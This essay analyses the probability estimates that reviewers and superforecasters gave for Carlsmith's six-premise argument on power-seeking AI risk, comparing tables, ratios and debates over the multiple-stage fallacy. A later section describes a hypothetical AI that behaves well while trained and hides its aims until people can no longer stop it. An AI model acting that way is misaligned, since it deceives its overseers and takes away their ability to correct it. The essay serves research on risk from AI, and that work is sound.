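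The other reviewers show less sign of anchoring. Excluding Soares's answers, the spreadsheet has 64 answers to individual premises, and nine match Carlsmith's exactly. Four of those nine are the 80% for Incentives, a round number that reviewers might well have chosen anyway. The overall probabilities also differ enormously, so anchoring clearly did not produce a consensus. It may still have drawn some reviewers closer to 5%, but this can't be measured from the published answers.

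Other methods of collecting expert judgement are designed to get private estimates before the experts can influence one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. In the more recent IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the results with the others, and then makes a second private estimate. These methods mainly limit experts' influence on each other, and would not have prevented a number printed in the background reading from influencing Carlsmith's reviewers.

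A simpler remedy would have been to send reviewers the report with his credences blanked out, collect their answers, and then show them his and let them revise. Asking for a first set of numbers before they read the report, based only on the definitions, would also have shown how far it changed their minds. Garfinkel wrote that the section on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had moved him most, but there is no earlier figure to compare with his answers. Blanking out the numbers would have worked better for newcomers than for Garfinkel, who already knew the earlier drafts.

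## How far apart were the reviewers' probabilities, and where did they part?

The twelve public reviewers' overall probabilities range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Soares's figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Eight of the twelve fall within Carlsmith's own range of 0.1% to 40%. Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist are below that range, and Kokotajlo and Soares are above it.

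In the table below, "Product" is a reviewer's answers multiplied together, and "Stated" is the overall figure the reviewer gave. "N/A" marks a missing answer. Soares's three premises leave out Incentives and merge the last three into one.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
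| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | not given | 95% (similar premise) | 95% for the last three together | merged | merged | 77% | above 77% |
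| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | N/A | at most 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | above 99% (unclear) | 50% | N/A | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (unclear) | none | below 0.001% |
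| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

### Averages of twelve people

If we treat "above 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%, the median overall probability is 2.75%, halfway between the sixth and seventh answers. The mean is much higher, about 17%, because Soares and Kokotajlo together account for 142 of the 201 percentage points in the sum. The mean of the other ten answers is about 6%. No reviewer gave a figure between 12% and 30%, so the mean of all twelve isn't close to anyone's estimate.

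Another common way to combine probabilities is the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the twelve figures and taking the twelfth root. It comes to about 1% and is sensitive to the lowest answers instead of the highest. If Thorstad had said 0.01%, the median would be the same and the ordinary mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean would rise to about 1.7%. Depending on the method, someone could therefore correctly report the reviewers' average as low as 1% or as high as 17%.

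These figures all depend on whom Open Philanthropy invited, so they are not estimates of expert opinion. The group was also small enough for two more reviews to shift the median, which rose from 2% for the first ten to 2.75% when Carlsmith added Lifland's and Levinstein's.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives figures from a survey of a much larger group, 1,321 AI researchers. Their median probability was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Their mean is close to the reviewers' mean, but this is probably a coincidence, given how much the latter depends on two people. The researchers also answered a broader question, about existential risk from AI in general and not only through Carlsmith's six premises. The survey suggests that Open Philanthropy did not create the reviewers' wide spread just by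 choosing people who disagreed. The researchers were also deeply divided, and a minority with high estimates pulled their mean far above their median too.

The reviewers look less sceptical if we take each premise separately. If we leave out missing answers and count Soares only under Timelines, the median answers are 70%, 80%, 57.5%, 65%, 50% and 85%. These multiply to about 9%, which is more than three times the median overall figure and well above Carlsmith's 5%. Catastrophe is the only premise where the median is lower than Carlsmith's probability.

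Several low totals depend heavily on one low answer, and the premise that received it differed between reviewers. Wallace's lowest answer was 10% for Timelines, Garfinkel's was 15% for Alignment Difficulty, the engineer's was 10% for High-Impact Failures, and Aschenbrenner's was 20% for Disempowerment. Taking the median answer for each premise removes their influence. All four reviewers thought the argument had a serious weak point, but they disagreed about where it was.

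### Dividing one reviewer by another

The columns also make it possible to find out where any two reviewers part. If each overall figure is a product of six credences, then the ratio between two overall figures is the product of the six separate ratios:

P(A) / P(B) = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × (a₃/b₃) × (a₄/b₄) × (a₅/b₅) × (a₆/b₆)

Here a₁ is reviewer A's credence in the first premise, b₁ is reviewer B's, and so on. A ratio near 1 means the premise contributes almost nothing to the gap. The next table gives the ratios for two pairs of reviewers.

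| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Carlsmith ÷ Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 750 | 1 |
| High-Impact Failures | 3 | 1 |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 2 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 1.9 |
| All six | about 2 million | about 10 |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, and their answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment account for a factor of 142,500. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's answers to these two questions and kept his other four, his product would rise from 0.00002% to about 3%, close to Tarsney's. If he instead adopted Kokotajlo's answers to the other four, including Incentives, it would still be below 0.001%.

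The two reviewers gave nearly the same answer for Timelines and exactly the same for Catastrophe. This agreement is surprising for two people who disagreed so much overall, and readers could easily miss it in the written reviews, because people tend to write about the points they dispute.

The agreement on Timelines may still be weaker than it looks, because the form covered only 2070. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, while Thorstad's 75% is compatible with expecting them decades later. Kokotajlo's 77% for 2070 was also fairly close to Carlsmith's 65%, but in the comments under Carlsmith's collected reviews, Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at 50% and took Carlsmith's to be about 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could well matter, especially for someone who expects more danger if the systems arrive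 early.

The ratios show which premises account for the gap between two reviewers' totals, but finding where a reviewer expects the argument to fail takes a different calculation. Thorstad gave a 25% chance that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070, and a 60% chance that they would be feasible but without strong incentives to build them (75% × 80%). Almost all of the remaining 15% covers cases where the incentives are strong but alignment is not especially difficult. So his answers imply that the argument most probably fails at Incentives, although that premise contributes only a factor of 4.5 to his disagreement with Kokotajlo.

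Kokotajlo posted a diagram of this kind for Carlsmith's credences. On those credences, the argument has a 35% chance of failing at Timelines, 13% at Incentives, 31% at Alignment Difficulty, 7% at High-Impact Failures, and 8% at Disempowerment. It has only about a 0.3% chance of failing at Catastrophe, because it so rarely gets that far.

### When the ratios and the prose disagree

In the form he returned to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner wrote that his two main disagreements with the report were about correction (whether people would stop misaligned systems) and catastrophe. But his probabilities differed most from Carlsmith's on timelines, by a factor of 2.6. He calculated an overall probability of about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines and 0.5% with his own.

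His description is still defensible. Disempowerment and Catastrophe together contribute a factor of 3.8, more than Timelines does. A disagreement about dates is also less fundamental than one about what would happen once the systems exist. If APS systems arrive in 2080, the danger falls after the report's deadline but is no smaller. The ratios don't distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement, so readers need the written review to tell them apart.

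His answers for the last two premises are also harder to separate than they look in the table. He gave 50% for Catastrophe, even though his 20% for Disempowerment already counted mostly catastrophic cases, which should put the Catastrophe figure near 100%. He gave the lower figure partly because he thought AI systems might end up with better values than humans have. He may also have discounted the mild cases twice, in which case his total should be closer to 1%.

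The order of the ratios 2.6, 2 and 1.9 doesn't mean much either. Aschenbrenner wrote only that he "might" put 25% on Timelines. If he had written 35%, the Timelines ratio would have been the smallest of the three. Carlsmith's own overall estimate more than doubled in about a year. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was not one of the twelve, did the same exercise in the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then decided he had set High-Impact Failures too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. He remarked that the difference from Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. That seems right, and it suggests ignoring ratios below about 2, though not a ratio of 750.

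Like Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, Wallace and the anonymous engineer reached similar totals from different estimates of the individual premises. Wallace and the engineer both gave 2% overall, but Wallace gave 10% for Timelines and 95% for High-Impact Failures, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, whereas the engineer expected them to exist but thought that early warnings and corrections would prevent very expensive failures.

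The difference is clearest if we assume that APS systems do become feasible by 2070, which means dividing each product by the Timelines credence:

- Wallace's probability of catastrophe rises to about 17%, or slightly less if we fill in his missing answer on Catastrophe.
- The engineer's rises only to 2.5%.
- Carlsmith's rises to about 8%.

Wallace looks more optimistic than Carlsmith overall, but he is about twice as pessimistic once APS systems are feasible. News of rapid progress towards these systems should therefore alarm him a good deal but barely worry the engineer.

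Comparisons like these require people to give a probability for each step, and researchers rarely ask for them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), into four components. It reports that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet collected expert estimates of them. Carlsmith's reviewers could not have supplied these estimates, because his premises are different from the four components. The paper therefore used illustrative values. For example, in an optimistic scenario that it links to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one component is 50% and each of the others is 1%.

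### Do the products match the stated totals?

Most reviewers' answers multiply to the overall probability they stated, apart from rounding. Levinstein's multiply to 11.4%, and he stated 12%. The engineer's multiply to 2.3%, and the engineer stated 2%. Wallace stated 2%, although his five answers multiply to 1.7% and a sixth answer could not have raised the product.

This agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because several reviewers evidently got their overall figure by multiplying their component probabilities. Lifland wrote out the multiplication. Garfinkel also multiplied, but would otherwise have guessed a total about five times higher. Other reviewers might have shown a similar gap if the form had asked for an overall judgement first.

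Kokotajlo is the one clear exception, since he thought the multiple-stage fallacy had made his product of 44% too low. The ratios explain that 44%, but not the other 21 points in his stated 65%.

Soares's figure is "above 77%" because he said in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 77% seemed a bit too low, partly because of the same fallacy and partly because he expected some catastrophes that would not satisfy all three premises. Those catastrophes should not count toward the figure in this column, since the form asked only about scenarios in which all the premises hold. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

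### Can anyone tell 0.1% from 1%?

The smallest credences in the table affect the products most and are probably the hardest to estimate. Raising an answer from 90% to 99% increases a product by a tenth. Raising Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty to 1%, and his 0.5% for Disempowerment to 5%, would increase his total a hundredfold. Few people can check whether their credence in a claim like this should be 1% or 0.1%, since they have not made thousands of similar judgements and seen how they turned out.

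Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a related problem with very small estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and if the chance of that is much larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. If A means "the argument is sound" and X is the catastrophe, then:

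P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that Thorstad were 99% confident in his own reasoning, and thought that Carlsmith's 5% would be the right figure if that reasoning failed. The 1% chance of failure would alone add 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, to his estimate, which is 2,500 times his stated total of 0.00002%. To keep that total, he would have to think there was less than a one in 250,000 chance that Carlsmith's figure was right, which is a great deal of confidence to place in a questionnaire answer. Ord and colleagues worried about this problem even for estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, where physicists could draw on well-tested theories.

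Aschenbrenner's overall 0.5% changes much less under the same test, because it leaves some room for error, while an estimate of one in five million leaves practically none. A 1% chance that Carlsmith was right instead would barely change the 0.5%, and a 10% chance would not quite double it.

One commenter under the collected reviews laughed at Thorstad's figure and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who divides the future into millions of possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability. This commenter still thought some of the numbers were ridiculous.

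Thorstad has since made a similar case for tiny probabilities himself, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) on his blog Reflective Altruism. He was discussing longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities, rather than his review. Among other things, he disputed the claim that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. He argued that countless strong claims about the future compete with one another, so most of them must be extremely improbable. For example, he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks people who want a higher number for their own favoured scenario should have to argue for it.

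The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied in the comments that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as the default. He also thought that some of Thorstad's confident judgements about future technology did not allow enough for model error.

Thorstad's argument works best for a long, detailed story selected from a great many rivals. It gives little support to his 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty, because that premise compares two engineering tasks, the first supposedly much harder than the second, and is not one of millions of mutually exclusive futures. Justifying such a low credence would take evidence about how AI systems are trained, or a good argument that the second task is no easier than the first.

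The argument gives more support to Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment, because it is a strong claim that people would lose power permanently and nearly everywhere. But this probability is conditional on the earlier premises. If they are true, alignment has turned out to be hard, which Thorstad put at a thousand to one against, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who had been so wrong about the technology should probably be less sure that people would regain control of it.

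## What happened when 21 superforecasters answered the same questions?

Superforecasters are chosen for their measured record of judging probabilities, which most of the twelve reviewers lacked. In 2022, Good Judgment, a company that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, asked 21 superforecasters to read Carlsmith's report and complete nearly the same form as the reviewers.

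The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project when it was looking for outside scrutiny of its own beliefs about AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, after the forecasters had sent in their first answers, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding.

Good Judgment labelled ten of the forecasters "AI experts" and eleven "non-experts". Neither the public spreadsheet of results nor Carlsmith's account of the project explains how Good Judgment picked the 21, how it decided who counted as an expert, or how many hours each forecaster spent on the report. The forecasters first worked alone, and Good Judgment had their answers by September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added their own forecasts. After a last round of updates in May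 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest answers, so the headline results come from a larger group than the original 21.

The table sets both stages beside Carlsmith's 2021 credences and the median answers of the twelve earlier reviewers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Twelve reviewers | 21 superforecasters, working alone | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
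| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Six figures multiplied* | 5.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall, as stated* | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their May 2023 medians imply a 42% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build APS systems, will have strong reasons to, and will find them hard to align, compared with 21% from his credences. But the superforecasters were much more confident that any resulting failures would cause less than a trillion dollars of damage, so multiplying the first four figures gives similar results, about 10% for them and 13.5% for him.

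Their estimates diverge after that. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's credences imply a 38% chance that the damage grows into an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

The group's answers also changed between the two stages, most of all on Catastrophe, where the median fell from 76.5% to 40%. The spreadsheet gives the original 21's first answers but no separate final figures for them, so it is unclear whether discussion changed people's minds or the newcomers held different views.

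### Did multiplying mislead them?

The superforecasters' survey had one question, in its last part, that the earlier reviewers never saw. It described the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether the product of a forecaster's credences differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The question was somewhat leading, since it gave several reasons why a product might be too low and none why it might be too high.

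The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but 18 of the 21 forecasters gave a single number for the overall probability. For 13 of those 18, the number matches the product of their own answers, allowing for rounding. So most of the forecasters either saw no large difference or reported the product anyway.

The exceptions are more informative. One AI expert's answers multiply to about 0.007%, but the expert's stated overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against a stated 15%. Rather than committing the fallacy, these experts may have forgotten to assume the earlier premises when judging the later ones. The first expert probably did, having given 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and then 5% overall. The anonymous computer scientist on the first panel seems to have made the same mistake.

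The superforecasters' figures have the same gap, with a stated median of 1% and a product of medians of 0.2%. This isn't good evidence of the fallacy either, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Among the twelve earlier reviewers, the product was higher than the stated median.

### AGI by 2070, and catastrophe by 2200

The superforecasters answered four further questions, which did not depend on Carlsmith's premises. They gave a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

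The questions are worded nearly identically to ones the Future Fund published in September 2022, so the fund's definition of AGI presumably applied. Under that definition, AI counts as AGI if, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world about as much as this would also count.

It is tempting to put the 6% next to the 1% and conclude that the superforecasters contradicted themselves, or that they became six times more worried once they were free of Carlsmith's six steps. But the 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and the 1% assumes nothing. To remove that assumption, we can multiply by the chance that AGI arrives in time:

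40% × 6% = 2.4%

This figure is rough because it again multiplies medians, and it still isn't comparable with the 1% because the deadlines are 130 years apart. If AGI arrived in 2065, there would be five years left for a catastrophe under the report's question and 135 under the supplementary one. The supplementary question also counts any catastrophe from loss of control, including one that never meets Carlsmith's conditions about incentives or alignment. Someone could therefore consistently believe both 1% and 2.4%. The 2.4% is harder to reconcile with the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the premise medians, although the longer deadline might explain even that difference.

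The two sets of answers are also about different kinds of AI. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI. Carlsmith noted that these forecasts could be consistent, since an APS system need only beat the best humans at some important tasks, but he wondered whether the definitions were different enough to justify so large a gap.

Other superforecasters have given a probability about a third as high as 40%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project in 2022, gave 13% for AGI by 2070, using almost the same definition.

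### Carlsmith's reasons for moving only a little

When Carlsmith published the results in October 2023, he wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view. He gave three main reasons for not moving further. The written arguments he had read had not persuaded him. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

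The first reason is weaker than it sounds, as Carlsmith partly acknowledges in a footnote. Forecasters may differ from other people more in how they weigh considerations than in which ones they know about, and weights are hard to defend in writing. If good forecasters' advantage comes from their weighting, their written reviews would seem unremarkable even if their forecasts were excellent.

His second reason has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International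 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

That is a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about 2070, but it doesn't support Carlsmith's number, since the more worried participants were not more accurate overall either. The errors on benchmarks are also mostly relevant to Timelines, where Good Judgment's panel gave a higher figure than he did. They provide little evidence about whether people could contain a misaligned system.

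The third reason is sound in principle, and it has a simple mathematical form. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(now) = P(lower result) × P(after lower result) + P(other result) × P(after other result)

As an invented example, suppose Carlsmith began at 10%, thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come out below him, and would have gone up to 14% if they had not. His estimate after a lower result should then be 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. If he had thought a lower result only 50% likely, he should have dropped to 6%. How far he should have moved therefore depends on what he expected beforehand. He thought he would have considered a lower figure more likely, but he acknowledged that he had not written down a forecast of the result, so readers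 cannot check this.

He also argued that Catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to the superforecasters. This is reasonable, but replacing their 40% with his 95% closes little of the gap, since it raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith compared himself with the experts in the 2022 tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. One participant replied that their own subgroup had hardly argued at all. A better comparison is a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and structured debate barely changed either estimate. Carlsmith's reaction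 was therefore at least typical, though not necessarily correct.

### Why collect numbers that the author will discount?

If an author can read 21 forecasts, most of them far below his own, and keep roughly the same estimate, readers can fairly ask what the forecasts were for. They have more reason to ask when the author works for an organisation that funds work on the risk. The Future Fund acknowledged this problem in its own case, conceding that outsiders could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake.

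One reply is that Carlsmith was not the only audience. Because the numbers are public, anyone who trusts superforecasters more than he does can use their 1% and ignore his reflections. Seventeen of the 21 also let Good Judgment publish their written reviews. An author who simply adopted his reviewers' median would also be of little use, because readers could no longer tell what his own argument had led him to believe.

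This answers the objection for readers, but not for the funder, which needs to know whether its own plans rest on a mistake. The Future Fund handled this better. It announced in advance which changes of view would significantly alter its thinking, and offered prizes of $500,000 or more for analysis that produced them. Its own probability of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, was 15%, and its lower threshold was 7%. Good Judgment's panel later gave 6%. The fund had not promised to adopt anyone's forecast, and by then it no longer existed, but it had at least set a public standard for judging its response. Carlsmith named no figure that would have changed his mind, and neither he nor Open Philanthropy seems to have said what a result of 1% should mean for Open Philanthropy's grants.

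### Knowledge of AI and a record of forecasting

Good Judgment marked ten of its forecasters as AI experts, so the spreadsheet allows a rough test of how knowledge of AI affects the answers. Working alone, the experts gave a higher median than the non-experts on Alignment Difficulty (65% against 40%) and a lower one on High-Impact Failures (13.5% against 40%). They apparently thought the technical problem was harder but trusted people more to catch failures before they became very expensive. Both groups' overall medians were well below 1%.

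The experts and non-experts differed most on Catastrophe, where the experts' median was 20% and the non-experts' was above 90%. It is hard to see why knowing about AI would make the permanent loss of human power seem less bad. With only ten people on one side, a few who misread the question could produce much of this difference, and at least two of the experts may have misread it.

One of the ten answered every question under two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the results. He also replaced several of a non-expert's answers, originally listed as 0.01%, because they seemed to him inconsistent with the written review. He discussed the changes with Good Judgment and disclosed them, but it would have been better if someone other than the author under review had made them.

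The superforecasters' past forecasting probably also left them inclined to expect things to stay much as they are. This habit usually makes forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. An event that would permanently end human control has never happened, so a forecaster with this habit will start with a very low probability. Whether that low estimate is justified depends on whether APS systems resemble earlier technologies.

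Even so, forecasters with good records do not always give low numbers. In 2022, Samotsvety, the group Lifland belonged to, answered almost the same question as Good Judgment's panel. Most of its forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report and discussed it section by section over several meetings. Their combined probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070, was 38%, compared with the panel's 6%. Their question was a little broader, since it included catastrophes other than loss of control. Some members also came from effective altruism, a charitable movement where worry about AI is common, but the five who had not been heavily involved in it before joining still gave 23%.

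The first panel's advantage was that Garfinkel's questions about planning and Soares's rebuilt argument gave Carlsmith something to answer or correct, whether or not their probabilities were any good. The superforecasters gave him better evidence that thoughtful people who had not been chosen for their opinions on AI could study his argument and still think the danger was small. Good Judgment also combined their forecasts after discussion. The tournament results support combining forecasts, since the median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual. The twelve reviewers had no comparable chance to question one another and revise.

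## Which weaknesses did the reviewers find, and what did the author change?

Carlsmith's reviewers objected mainly to his reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power, his method of multiplying six credences, his doubts that anyone would stop a rogue system, and the vagueness of some central terms. He replied to most of these objections at length and conceded several points, but he changed far less in the report itself. Within about a year, however, he had more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

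### The robot and the fire exit

Carlsmith had claimed that if a planning system's objectives are faulty, we should expect "in general and by default" that it will sometimes seek power in unintended ways. Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report. In the review form he returned to Open Philanthropy, he described a robot that seems to be a counterexample. Its trainers repeatedly penalise anything close to violence. They also penalise it for using doors marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training building has only one such door. The robot learns to avoid violence in general, but only that particular door. In a new building it stays peaceful and occasionally uses a fire exit. Its objectives are faulty, so it is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, but the fault gives it no reason to seek power.

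Carlsmith called the example useful. He suggested that some objectives are to bring about an outcome, while others limit how a system may act. Instrumental convergence fits the first kind better, since money and computing power don't obviously help a system that merely fails to care about fire exits. His thesis had deliberately covered both kinds, and he wrote that this was "an area worth further clarity on my part".

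Garfinkel suggested dropping the general thesis of instrumental convergence and asking directly how likely a system is to seek power in unintended ways. Carlsmith thought this might well be better, because developers don't need to get every objective right if they can remove power-seeking. The traditional argument from faulty objectives could therefore be "unnecessarily circuitous". This was a large concession, because instrumental convergence was his main link between ordinary design faults and the loss of human control.

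Garfinkel's next example was a toy car that first chooses whether to turn on its engine. It can take an enormous number of routes with the engine on but can only stay put with it off, so nearly every possible goal favours turning it on. But if the trainers penalise the car for doing so, it will soon learn not to. Finer speed control would multiply the available routes without making it any harder to train the car to leave its engine off. Garfinkel concluded that the share of possible goals that favour power may be a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to seek it. He acknowledged that this was about the simplest case imaginable and that a system able to plan might be different.

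Garfinkel also doubted that human behaviour supports the thesis. People do seek power, but evolution often rewarded them for violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for opportunistic murder. Even with that history, most people who notice that a horrifying act would serve their ends decide not to commit it. He saw no reason why training couldn't produce a stronger and more reliable version of this restraint.

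Carlsmith said this possibility was one of his main sources of optimism, but he saw two difficulties. Trainers who penalise one kind of harm may get a system that does the most similar thing they forgot to penalise, such as freezing people instead of killing them. They also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because a useful system has to keep running and learn new things.

Carlsmith worried more about a system that behaves well for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want as much knowledge as possible, work out that people would stop it if it pursued this too openly, and behave well until they no longer could. Its trainers would keep rewarding it in the meantime. Garfinkel's argument that trainers would notice a system's clumsy early attempts at conquest doesn't address this case, because the system wouldn't make any early attempts. Carlsmith admitted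 that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and he said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

Garfinkel thought it was still an open question whether AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or exploding trousers. Early planes crashed because flying safely is harder than just flying. Exploding trousers would be easy to make on purpose, by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident.

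Thorstad asked for a positive argument that AI systems would seek power. In 2023 he explained that almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, could better achieve its goals with more power, but it does not follow that a toad is disposed to take power from humanity. Carlsmith later accepted part of this. He wrote that to show real systems would seek power, one must assess more broadly how well people can control the systems' objectives, abilities and circumstances. The report had a section on this, but he called it "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument". Alignment Difficulty, the premise on which Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's credences differed most, therefore had the least complete argument.

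### Did six steps make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares accused the report of the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to assign each step a probability near 50%, so the number of steps largely determines the result. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, which made Soares suspect that the format had produced it.

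The total is certainly sensitive to small changes. If we add ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's credences and cap the last at 100%, his 5% becomes about 13%:

75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100% = 12.7%

Few people can tell a 65% belief from a 75% one. But taking ten points off each credence lowers the estimate to 1.6%, so its sensitivity to small changes doesn't alone show that 5% is too low. Soares gave two reasons to think the errors all go the same way. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, even when these are justified. They also tend to forget that if the first few steps come true, this may be due to a common cause that makes the remaining steps much more likely.

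An invented example shows how the second mistake happens. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Two bad steps each have a 10% chance in the competent world and a 70% chance in the incompetent one. Someone who doesn't know which world this is should give each step 40%. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, but the chance of both steps is higher:

0.5 × (10% × 10%) + 0.5 × (70% × 70%) = 25%

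If the first step happens, the world is probably the incompetent one, so the second step should get 62.5% instead of 40%. Carlsmith gave 40% to both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and a correction of this size to Disempowerment would raise his overall estimate from 5% to 8%.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts, and that multiplying the probabilities of those parts is then the right method. His example was a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are, and that a common cause connecting the steps should become a premise itself. He could think of a few such causes, including very rapid AI progress, general human incompetence, and Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky being "right about stuff". But the technical difficulty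 of alignment seemed to him to have little to do with when APS systems arrive or how well governments respond.

Soares then tested the effect on himself. His three-step estimate was 77%, and his quick answers to Carlsmith's six premises gave 69%, so the longer version lowered his figure by eight points even though he was watching for the fallacy. But he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart, so the number of steps seems to explain only a small part of their disagreement. Soares acknowledged that most of it was about AI and people's competence.

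He also argued that the report made survival look too easy, since humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. An equally natural argument could require several things to go right for humanity to survive. In his example, people need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this alternative helpful but pointed out that people might survive without all three. A fair comparison of the two arguments needs an estimate, for each list of conditions, of what happens when one of them fails. Carlsmith had included one for his own list by adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit the premises.

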